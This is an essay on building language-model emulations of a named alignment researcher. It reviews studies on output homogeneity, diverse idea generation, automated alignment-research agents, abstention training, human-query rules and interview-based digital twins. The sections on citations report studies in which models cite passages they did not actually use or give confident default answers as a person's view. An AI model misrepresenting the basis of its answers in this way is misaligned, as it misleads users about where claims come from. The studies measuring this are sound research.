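Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that running each emulation on a different company's model may not solve the problem. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page.

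*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they score as similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32% of response pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, scored above 0.8. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

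Neither paper has a human baseline, and people may also mostly compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the answers they received.

Another of their tests used a persona, as emulation does. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made their responses much more varied on measures of meaning. With the strongest rewordings, including this one, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet persona, a change that chance could explain. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that prompting can make individual ideas more novel while the models' ideas as a group remain alike.

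In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found a pattern in research ideas similar to the one in metaphors. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier works that it had probably drawn on. They gave the titles and abstracts of these works to nine models and asked for a new idea. An automatic judge then sorted the human and model ideas by the kind of gap they addressed. Connecting separate strands of research was the main aim of 12% of the human ideas, compared with 47 to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model.

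In a closer look at two of the models, their ideas for the same paper were more similar to each other (0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 and 0.78). Human ideas proposed replacing a specific component 9% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the models' ideas. Letting a model reason at length before answering worsened the problem, raising the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% for one model and from 52% to 59% for another.

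The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because thousands of research teams produced the human ideas and any one researcher would also look narrow beside all of them. Peer reviewers had also selected the human ideas. For a panel of emulations, it matters more that all nine models leaned in the same direction, since switching between them would not restore the missing variety.

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to emulation than the studies above, whose models were not imitating anyone. In it, a model suggested a research direction for each of 95 real AI researchers. When the model had only a biography and paper titles, the similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.704. When it had a much fuller profile, covering the person's line of work, tools and unsolved problems,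 the average was 0.706. The fuller profiles slightly improved the suggestions' rated fit but did not make them more different from one another.

An explicit penalty for repetition worked better. The model wrote five suggestions per researcher, and software chose among them, avoiding any that resembled earlier choices. The average fell to 0.608, and the suggestions fitted the researchers almost as well as before.

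The suggestions were not interchangeable even without this step. In a pilot with 24 researchers, only four received a suggestion that nearly duplicated someone else's. An automatic judge rated the suggestions 0.77 for fit with the intended researcher and 0.59 for fit with the others. Some of that gap must come from subject matter, because most of the others worked in different areas. The suggestions were also meant to be useful to the researchers, not to predict their ideas. Because the profiles stop in 2022, a builder could compare such suggestions with what the same people published later, provided the model had not trained on those papers.

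### Being right and finding something new

Defenders of a consensus default can reply that most heterodox views are wrong. Someone deciding whether to support licences may do better following the field than following even a perfect emulation of Marwick. The emulation would also predict her views correctly more often if it stayed near the consensus on topics her writing doesn't cover, because shrinkage toward the consensus is the best policy on average. This is a strong reply for a user who needs one answer and must act on it.

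Research is different because a field can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Suppose the approach that most researchers favour has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and each unorthodox approach has a 5% chance. A single team should choose the consensus approach. Ten teams that all choose it still have only a 30% chance if the approach itself is either right or wrong. But if one team takes it and the other nine each take a different unorthodox approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is

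1 − 0.7 × 0.95⁹ = 0.56

provided that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Nearly all the unorthodox teams will fail, and the field is still much better off.

This example also shows how much fidelity to Marwick could add. Suppose she is good at choosing which unorthodox approaches to try, so that each of hers has a 10% chance of success. The overall chance then rises from 56% to 73%, but the builder gains those 17 points only if the emulation has learned her judgment and not just to contradict the field.

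Correlation between attempts also reduces the expected quality of the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten independent ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. If their quality is correlated at 0.8, that advantage falls to 0.69 standard deviations. This all assumes that someone can recognise a success. If nobody can test the ideas, nine bad ones waste time and may persuade people.

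In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher considered a community with two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. Each additional person using a method raises its chance of success by less than the one before, so the community may do best if some people use the method that everyone considers worse. Scientists who chose the better method would all use the same one, but Kitcher showed that a desire for credit could lead some of them to the less popular method, where they may have a better chance of being first. Emulations have no careers, so a builder who wants them to try different approaches has to assign them.

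Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon objected that Kitcher's scientists know too much about each method's chances and about what everyone else is doing. In their own 2009 model, simulated scientists explore a landscape where each location is an approach and its height is the approach's scientific significance. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. The mavericks did much better, and adding a few to a group of followers helped the group.

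The model has serious critics, though it seems to offer a good argument for emulating Marwick. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified errors behind its conclusions and showed that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. Thoma (2015) blamed implausible assumptions for the result that everyone should be a maverick. In her alternative model, people who open up new areas and people who work through them benefit from one another.

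In Kevin Zollman's model, from *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), simulated scientists test whichever of two theories they currently think is better and share their results. If everyone sees every result immediately, an unlucky early run can lead the whole group to abandon the better theory, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that share less, or whose members start with extreme views, keep testing both theories for longer and more often settle on the better one. If a group has both features, its members may never agree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that the benefit of sharing less depends heavily on the model's settings and appears mainly when the problem is hard.

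Emulations built on a single base model begin with similar beliefs, so they resemble Zollman's fully connected group even before they communicate. Many alignment problems are also hard in the relevant sense, because the differences between approaches are small and few results are clear.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tested something close to this with AI agents that do alignment research without imitating anyone. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods.

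When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, such as having the model train on its own predictions. Starting each agent with a different, deliberately vague direction kept the team exploring a wider range of methods, and the team improved faster and reached a score of 0.97. The undirected team still scored almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study. Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work.

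A later study found less benefit from variety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The agents converged heavily on whichever method dominated the literature. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of their proposals used the same basic training method. Scores kept improving anyway, and teams that explored more widely did not do better.

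The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety and started a new run from each. These runs did no better than runs where the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. In two further runs, the agents could use only methods that an automatic judge considered novel. Both matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks they were optimising. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

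The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. The earlier one assigned loose directions, while the later one gave the agents a specific proposal to implement before trying anything else. The dominant method may also have suited many of the later study's problems. On some problems, the agents abandoned their initial consensus when another method scored better.

Given these results, the builder of an emulation of Marwick has to show that it does better than a team of plain agents, each given a different one-line direction, which takes almost no effort to set up. This standard is demanding because, in the later study, even experienced researchers' ideas did not improve on the agents' own choices.

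However, both studies used problems with a numerical score, so an agent could see when its default approach was failing. Many questions people would ask an emulated alignment researcher have no such score, and a mistaken consensus could persist indefinitely. Anthropic expects that as ideas become easier to produce, the main difficulty will be evaluating them. Marwick has written a great deal about what counts as good evidence, so her emulation might be better at criticising other agents' experiments than at proposing its own.

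## Getting the emulation to say that the record is silent

A default answer does less harm if the user knows it is a default. A builder can require the emulation to cite a passage for each answer, train it to abstain when the corpus contains no answer, or have the software pass the question to the researcher.

### Citing the passage behind an answer

Suppose Marwick's emulation has to label every claim about her views as stated, inferred or unsupported. A claim is stated if a passage in the corpus contains the view, inferred if the view follows from what she wrote on other questions, and unsupported otherwise. The emulation must include the supporting passages for every stated or inferred claim.

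In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) recommend similar tags for chatbots that remember their users. They gave twelve models three facts about an invented person and six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model judged whether the facts supported each claim. On average, 42% of the claims rested on a stereotype or on nothing. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Part of this gap comes from the tasks, because nobody can describe a person's apartment from three facts about their job and hobbies. But models do seem to make fewer unsupported claims when they have to show evidence.

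A citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six fairly small open models by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have taken it from memory. This happened in 1.2 to 15.7% of the cases they could classify, generally more often in larger models of the same family. In the four largest models, 89 to 100% of these remembered answers carried a citation, although the fact was no longer in any passage. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the remembered answers from the others.

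A model can also cite a passage because it shares words with the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had retrieved but not cited. On questions based on Wikipedia, the model then cited that passage for 9 to 15% of the claims. Further training that rewarded correct answers didn't reduce the problem. An emulation of Marwick might similarly cite her remarks on thresholds in neural networks to support an opinion on licensing thresholds.

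A builder can adapt the substitution test to opinions, for example by editing Marwick's blog post so that she argues against publishing weights, then asking the emulation whether weights should be published. If the answer still favors publication, it didn't depend on the post. But a strong model may detect the edit. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested objected to the altered source in about a quarter of cases.

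Inferred answers are the hardest to check. Readers can verify a stated view by reading the cited passage, but the passages cited for an inferred view are about something else, and the model supplies the step from them to the answer. Marwick's strictness about evidence is a good reason to expect her to doubt the new method for detecting deception. The emulation could also cite the passages that show this strictness for an answer on licensing, but they support either side of that question. A checker that accepts only explicit statements would reject both answers, including the useful one about deception, while one that accepts any relevant passage would accept both.

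One partial remedy is to have the model argue for the opposite answer from the same passages. If someone who knows Marwick's work finds both arguments equally good, the right label is "unsupported". The model's own labels are less dependable. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, most models were fairly good at ranking their own responses by how much was made up, but one estimated its rate of unsupported claims at 13%, compared with the judge's estimate of 49%.

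Labels of this kind already exist in emulations of real researchers. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) built emulations of two heritage scholars from their publications, with written rules about the limits of the corpus, when to mark uncertainty and where each habit of reasoning came from. Three senior academics judged the emulations' peer reviews and supervision to be of professional quality. Deng and Liu didn't test whether the emulations marked uncertainty in the right places, so the study is little help in judging how the rules work on topics where the record is silent.

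### Training on questions without an answer

An emulation can't label an answer correctly unless it detects that the corpus doesn't contain one, and this is harder with a search tool that always returns its closest matches. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents with a tool that could refuse to return matches. With an ordinary tool, three of the agents abstained on an average of 24% of unanswerable questions. An instruction in the prompt raised this to 32%, and a refusal from the tool raised it to 84%. The refusal had little effect on the other three, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which went from 1.4% to 3.2%. Because the effect varies so much between models, a builder has to test the particular model being used.

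The tool also has to recognise when the corpus has no answer. *REMem* (2026) compared memory systems on a benchmark with roughly 440 questions that the stored conversations couldn't answer. The best system identified 57% of these and wrongly refused about 90 questions that did have answers. A more cautious one identified 84% but wrongly refused nearly 600.

Fine-tuning can be a more direct way to teach a model to abstain. The builder adds questions that Marwick never addressed to the training set, with "The record does not say" as the correct answer. The choice of questions matters a great deal. In their work on unfamiliar examples, Kang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to reply "I don't know" to trivia questions that the pretrained model did badly on, and another to give that reply to an equal number of questions chosen at random. The first copy abstained more as new questions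 became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 training questions about Marwick, and the corpus doesn't answer 200 of them. If the builder labels those 200 for abstention, the model can learn what they have in common. If the builder labels a random 200 instead, about 160 of them will have answers in the corpus, and nothing will distinguish the labeled questions from the rest. The model can then do no better than abstain 20% of the time, whether or not the corpus has an answer. It would withhold a fifth of Marwick's published views and still make up answers to four-fifths of the questions the corpus doesn't answer.

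In the trivia experiment, the label depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. In an emulation, it has to depend on what the corpus contains, which can be almost the reverse. The model has learned the licensing debate well, although Marwick never joined it, and her published heterodox views are hard for it to predict. If the training questions on which the corpus is silent are mostly about obscure subjects, the model may learn to abstain whenever a subject is obscure. It would then answer questions about licensing and abstain on opinions she has published. *CHARM* (2026) makes the same distinction for role-play, where a model may have learned a fact that its character should not know.

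If the emulation has the corpus in its prompt, a builder can avoid this by training on pairs of examples that ask the same question. In one, the prompt includes Marwick's passages on the question, and the target is her answer. In the other, those passages are removed, and the target is a reply that the record does not say. Since only the text in the prompt differs, the model can't use the subject of the question to decide whether to answer. The training set also needs questions whose answers can be inferred from Marwick's writing, with the inferred answer and the passages supporting it as the target. Otherwise the emulation will learn to abstain on everything she didn't spell out.

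The wording of the reply matters too. *RoleMRC* (2025), a set of training data for role-playing models, has one group of refusals for questions that the supplied passages don't answer and another for questions beyond the character's knowledge. Marwick does have an opinion on licensing, so her emulation should say that the passages don't give it, not that she doesn't know. *PassiveQA* (2026) also distinguishes a topic that is missing from the record from one that the record covers without the needed information. In the second case, the user may still want to read what she wrote on the topic.

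An emulation that declines to answer a direct question can still reveal a default view when asked an indirect one. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, simulated people who had supposedly never heard of a real item with favourable facts behind it still rated it 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than an invented item with a similar name. Likewise, an emulation that declines to give Marwick's view on licences might still favour licences when a user asks it to rank five policy proposals. The training questions should therefore include some indirect ones.

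### Asking Marwick when the hypotheses disagree

The software can also pass a question to the real person. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built digital twins of 88 crowd workers. GPT-4o predicted each worker's answers from earlier ones, and the software accepted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 75%. Otherwise, the question went to the worker. The twins answered 51% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale. On the remaining questions, their predictions would have been off by about 1.48. The model's confidence was therefore informative, but a model can also be confident because it has a strong default answer. A model that gives "favour" a probability of 90% on licensing would pass this threshold without any information about Marwick's view.

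Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposed a more careful rule. Their program, the imitator, learns to act like a demonstrator, who here would be Marwick. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how she makes choices, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever she makes a choice herself. For each new question, the imitator:

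- ranks the hypotheses by weight, and keeps those with at least a fraction α of the combined weight of themselves and everything ranked above them
- finds, for each possible answer, the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it
- gives each answer with that lowest probability, and asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over

Suppose α is 0.01 and two hypotheses about Marwick remain, with weights of 60% and 40%. The question is whether researchers should delay publishing a method that could help attackers. The leading hypothesis assigns probability 1 to her saying yes, and the other assigns probability 1 to her saying no. The lowest probability for each answer is therefore zero, so the imitator always asks her. Both hypotheses assign probability 1 to her saying no to a second question, whether a model's written reasoning is good evidence of how it reached its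 conclusion, so the imitator answers that one without asking her.

Real hypotheses would be less certain. If one assigns a 90% chance to a yes on delayed publication and the other assigns 20%, the lowest probability from either is 20% for yes and 10% for no, so the imitator asks the remaining 70% of the time. If it asks and she says yes, the weights change to 87% and 13%. After three such answers to similar questions, the weaker hypothesis has less than 1% of the weight and drops out, and the imitator stops asking.

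Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over the imitator's whole life is finite, so the imitator has to ask less and less often, though it may never stop. They also prove that the true hypothesis stays on the list permanently with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. As long as it stays, the imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's. Anything that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely, provided the world reacts to both in the same way.

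In the toy example, the imitator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency and started with about half a million hypotheses. It asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in 20 runs.

The proofs assume that one hypothesis on the list is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. The builder also has to set α well below that hypothesis's prior weight without knowing the weight. The limit on queries is also very loose. With two possible answers, a prior weight of 1% and an α of 0.0001, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which is too large to help a builder predict how often Marwick would have to answer.

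### When every hypothesis shares the consensus

Suppose the user asks about licensing, which Marwick opposes. The two leading hypotheses still have weights of 60% and 40% and disagree about delayed publication, but both put the chance that she favours licences at 100%, because most people who write like her do. The imitator therefore gives the consensus answer and never asks. If the hypotheses instead put that chance at 95% and 90%, the imitator asks only 5% of the time.

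This doesn't contradict the proofs, which apply only while the true hypothesis is on the list. In the earlier mixture of two types of author, the type that opposes licences had 10% of the weight. With α at 0.01, it would stay on the list, and the imitator would query Marwick every time. The rule is therefore much safer than giving the most likely answer. But when small misjudgments of her prose moved the odds to about 1,300 to 1, that type's weight fell below 0.1%, and the same α would remove it. A smaller α would keep it but lead to more queries on other subjects, and no value of α can add a hypothesis that was never on the list.

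Because a language model doesn't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, a builder would probably approximate one by fine-tuning several emulations on different samples of the corpus and asking Marwick when they disagree. They would all inherit the base model's default, so they could easily agree on licensing, where the corpus adds nothing. Agreement is reassuring only if it depends on her writing. If no passage states or clearly implies the answer, and a version with no corpus gives the same one, the software should send her the question even if the emulations agree.

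### The cost of abstaining

An emulation that abstains on every new problem is honest but of little use. *Staying In Character* (2026) tests fictional characters on 2,442 questions they could answer and 1,944 they should refuse. An agent that refused everything would be right 44% of the time, so a builder needs to score answers and refusals separately.

Suppose a user asks Marwick's emulation 100 questions. Her writing answers 20 of them directly, implies answers to another 40 and doesn't cover the remaining 40. If the emulation answers only the first 20, it does little more than search her papers. If it also answers the 40 that require inference and gets 75% of them right, the user gets 30 more correct answers and 10 wrong ones. Sending the last 40 to Marwick, at five minutes each, would take more than three hours of her time, which is hard to reconcile with plans to run hundreds of copies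 of the emulation.

How certain the emulation should be before it answers depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In a reward-based version of their experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under those rewards, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 60%. In the worked example, Marwick has about a 65% chance of favouring licences, so a perfectly calibrated emulation would still give the consensus answer. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure is therefore different from training it to report that the record is silent.

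The emulation could also give its best guess with a warning. Asked about licensing, it might reply that Marwick's writings don't address the question, that most of her field favours licences, and that her other views make her somewhat more likely than her colleagues to oppose them. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026), a method for correcting the answers of digital twins, similarly recommends labelling such output as a model's prediction and basing consequential decisions on human data. A guess like this can be used as criticism of a draft, but anyone who wants to quote Marwick on licensing has to ask her.

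## Interviewing the researcher to fill the gaps

Marwick can't answer every question that an emulation passes on to her, but she might spare two hours for an interview before anyone uses it. The builder would add the transcript to her corpus, and if the interviewer had asked about licensing, the emulation could answer questions about it from the transcript. An interview would let the builder choose which topics to add to the corpus, which so far covers what Marwick chose to write about.

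### A thousand two-hour interviews

The best evidence on interviews comes from simulations of the general public. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews. They first used GPT-4o, then repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 in a 2026 revision. Three of the authors have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

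An AI interviewer questioned participants by voice, following a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier interview study of Americans' lives and opinions. The researchers chose this script because it had not been written with their tests in mind. After each reply, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. On average, it added 82 follow-ups to the 99 scripted questions, and each participant's replies came to about 6,500 words.

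The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living circumstances. After removing questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview script, the researchers had Claude predict each person's answers to the remaining 150 from different kinds of background material. They compared the results with several benchmarks:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
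|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time, so that figure is a rough ceiling on accuracy. Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews raised accuracy 10 points above that baseline, closing half the gap to the ceiling, and interviews and surveys together closed two-thirds of it. The fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B, did best, but it had trained on other participants' answers to the same 150 questions. To train a model of Marwick this way, a builder would need answers from many of her colleagues.

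The personal material also moved the simulations away from the model's default. Simulations given only demographics matched those given no personal information 75% of the time and matched the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the simulations given no personal information 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. The Columbia team's twins, by contrast, stayed closer to the blank twin than to the person even with the full record.

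Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the simulated sample, such as too little variety and opinions that fit together too well. Using interviews and surveys together removed a median of 53.5% of the distortion seen in simulations based on demographics alone. But the simulated people's opinions were still too predictable from one another. The average correlation between pairs of answers was 0.21, down from 0.36 with demographics alone but above the 0.12 among the real people.

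### Where the extra accuracy came from

In a supplement, the researchers investigated why interviews help. They had Claude read 200 transcripts and label, for each survey question, whether the person had stated the answer, implied it or done neither. People had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. The combined share was 70% for questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% for political attitudes and votes and 24% for social and moral attitudes.

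On questions where the person had neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, interview simulations still beat demographic ones by 5 points. The overall gain was 9 points, so if these 200 people were typical, the gain must have been about 15 points, three times as large, on questions where the interview did contain a basis for the answer. The 5-point gain is the closest the study comes to measuring how much interviews help on topics they don't cover. But Claude made both the labels and the predictions, so it may have used hints in the transcripts that it didn't count as implying an answer.

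The "implied" answers relied on very different kinds of inference. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, so they almost certainly had no supervisor at work. Another participant's view on the death penalty was inferred from their statement that they were very liberal on almost everything. The second inference relies on what liberals usually think, so it could easily fail for someone like Marwick.

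When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, still well above the 60.4% for demographics. As with longer survey records, the returns diminish quickly, although a random fifth of a broad interview still touches on many subjects. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the content mattered much more than how people spoke.

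### A result that interviews didn't improve

The participants also played five economic games for real money. In one, they decided how much of $5 to share with another participant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 when given demographics and 0.29 when given interviews and surveys, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28.

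This could show that interviews fail on subjects they don't cover. No participant had said how they would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth doing for predicting behaviour around exercise and fitness.

Explanations other than missing information are also possible. With or without the personal material, the simulations made choices closer to the earnings-maximising ones than people did, and a bias like that can hide what a model has learned about individuals. People may also describe themselves as more generous than they are when money is at stake, so even an interview that covered generosity thoroughly could mislead. Room for improvement was also limited, since people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average.

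Fine-tuning the model on other participants' choices stopped it from overestimating selfishness. Its error was then 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographics alone, so the interviews added almost nothing even without the original bias. This suggests that the interviews lacked the relevant information, but the evidence is inconclusive because the fine-tuned model overestimated generosity and gave nearly everyone the same answer. A better test would be to add a few questions about sharing money to half of the interviews and check whether predictions improve for those people.

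The games are therefore consistent with the worry about silent topics but don't prove it. The 5-point gain on survey questions the interview didn't cover suggests that an interview can help a little with new questions, at least when they are also about opinions or circumstances.

### Interviews that already exist

Many researchers have already given public interviews. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) collected such interviews with 1,000 public figures, including scientists and academics, averaging 11.5 hours per person. For 100 people with plenty of material, GPT-4.1 answered questions from their most recent interviews using only the earlier ones. Three other models rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer matched what the person had said.

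GPT-4.1's average score rose by 0.25 to 0.40, depending on the judge, when it was given the 100 most relevant earlier questions and answers as well as the person's name. The gain was 0.45 to 0.67 for the quarter of new questions most similar to any an interviewer had asked the person before. For the least similar quarter, it was 0.14 to 0.24, or roughly a fifth to a third as much.

Marwick might benefit more than these people did, because GPT-4.1 had probably learned a lot about them in training and could use that knowledge when given only their names. On the other hand, even the most novel quarter of the questions was partly covered by what people had already said, since an interviewer can ask in a new way something the person has answered while talking about something else.

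The researchers also fine-tuned a small open model on each person's interviews. This improved the match with the person's personality, but the model's answers contradicted known facts about the person 16.6% of the time, compared with 13.8% when the same model had 100 earlier questions and answers in its prompt. Someone building an emulation from a new transcript should probably put it in the prompt rather than fine-tune on it, at least if the model is small.

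### Expected information gain

Suppose the builder has time to ask Marwick one more question and wants to predict her view on licensing, topic B. Her papers already make clear her view on topic A, how much to distrust the reasoning a model writes out. As before, views on the two topics correlate at 0.3, so the variance remaining on B after accounting for A is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

If everything follows a bell curve, the variance that an answer Q removes is

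(covariance of Q and B, given A)² / (variance of Q, given A)

The builder is considering three questions. One is whether Marwick trusts a model's account of its own mistakes. Answers to this question correlate at 0.9 with A and 0.3 with B. The builder can mostly predict her answer from A, so little of it is new. After accounting for A, the answer's covariance with B is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.03 and its variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so learning the answer reduces the variance of B by 0.03²/0.19, or about 0.005.

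Another question is whether she trusts governments to regulate technology competently. Suppose answers to this question are unrelated to A but have a correlation of 0.6 with B. Her answer then removes 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance in B.

The builder could also ask the researcher about licences. Her reply would be her settled view plus some noise, because she might misunderstand the question or word her answer carelessly. If the noise has a variance of 0.25, the reply reduces the variance in the builder's estimate of her view, which starts at 0.91, by 0.91²/(0.91 + 0.25), or about 0.71.

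Expected information gain generalises this comparison to any kind of question and answer. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956. It is

uncertainty about the target now − average uncertainty about the target after the answer

The average runs over all the answers the person might give, weighted by their probability, because the interviewer has to choose the question before hearing the reply. Statisticians measure the uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. For bell curves, the gain is half the base-2 logarithm of the variance before divided by the variance after:

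| Question | Variance removed | Variance left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' accounts of their mistakes | 0.005 | 0.905 | 0.004 bits |
| Trust in government | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.36 bits |
| Licences | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.11 bits |

The builder would learn almost nothing about licensing from asking Marwick about models' accounts of their mistakes, though an interviewer who had just read her papers would be tempted to ask. Marwick would have plenty of interesting things to say on that subject.

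The measure depends on the probabilities used, so a language model's default can distort it. If the model gives a 90% probability that Marwick favours licences, asking her directly is worth 0.47 bits, provided she answers accurately. At the mistaken odds of 1,300 to 1 from the earlier example, the same question would seem to be worth only 0.009 bits, and software that picked questions by expected gain would skip it.

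### Software that chooses its own questions

The simplest way to automate an interview is to tell a language model to ask good questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4, calling the approach GATE. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no or about concrete borderline cases. GPT-4 then predicted each participant's judgments of new examples, such as which articles they would read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

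GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better on every subject, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less demanding.

Later systems calculate which question to ask. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's own probabilities to estimate each question's expected information gain, then asks the question with the highest estimate. It did substantially better than a model given only a prompt at 20 Questions and at working out users' preferences. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) is related work on amortising this calculation, which means doing most of it during training instead of repeating it before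 every question.

In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) use data on other people to choose questions for a new person. They first train a model on many people's answers to many questions, so that it learns which answers tend to go together. The model then simulates the new person's possible replies to each candidate question and estimates how much those replies would reduce uncertainty about a chosen target. In one example, a pupil gets a question about sharing 3.9 litres of juice among 13 friends wrong, and simpler follow-up questions reveal that the pupil can divide but struggles with decimals. The method consistently beat the alternatives in tests on 20 Questions, opinion polls and student assessment.

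Adaptive questioning can also save time. *TestAgent* (2025), which gives people psychological and educational tests through conversation, reports more accurate results than the best earlier methods, with 20% fewer questions.

For ordinary opinions, a builder can train such a system on existing surveys. Marwick's field has no comparable dataset, so the builder would first have to ask dozens of researchers the same questions. Without those data, the builder would have to get the correlations from the language model, which tends to overstate how strongly opinions correlate. The system would then overestimate how informative indirect questions are, such as the one about trust in government.

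### An interview plan for Marwick

There seem to be no tests of these methods on researchers, so a plan for Marwick has to borrow from work on other people. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that predictions about a person depend on finding the earlier answers that matter for the question, not simply on having more of them. Its method first analyses the target questions to find out what an answer might depend on. Marwick's builder could do this before the interview, using questions users are likely to ask the emulation.

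The interview should concentrate on topics where Marwick probably disagrees with her field, because the model's default answer is already right on the others. To find these topics, the builder could turn the likely questions into 100 short statements and have her mark whether she agrees with each. At ten seconds per statement, this takes about 17 minutes. If her answers differ from her colleagues' answers in a poll on 25 statements, the interviewer can spend most of the remaining time on those. Park and colleagues found survey answers more useful for predicting attitudes and interviews more useful for background and work, which is another reason to use both.

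A list of statements includes only topics the builder thought of, so the interviewer should also ask Marwick which widely held views in her field she thinks are wrong. She can search her own opinions much better than a model can, and this question works even if the model's predictions about her are confident but wrong.

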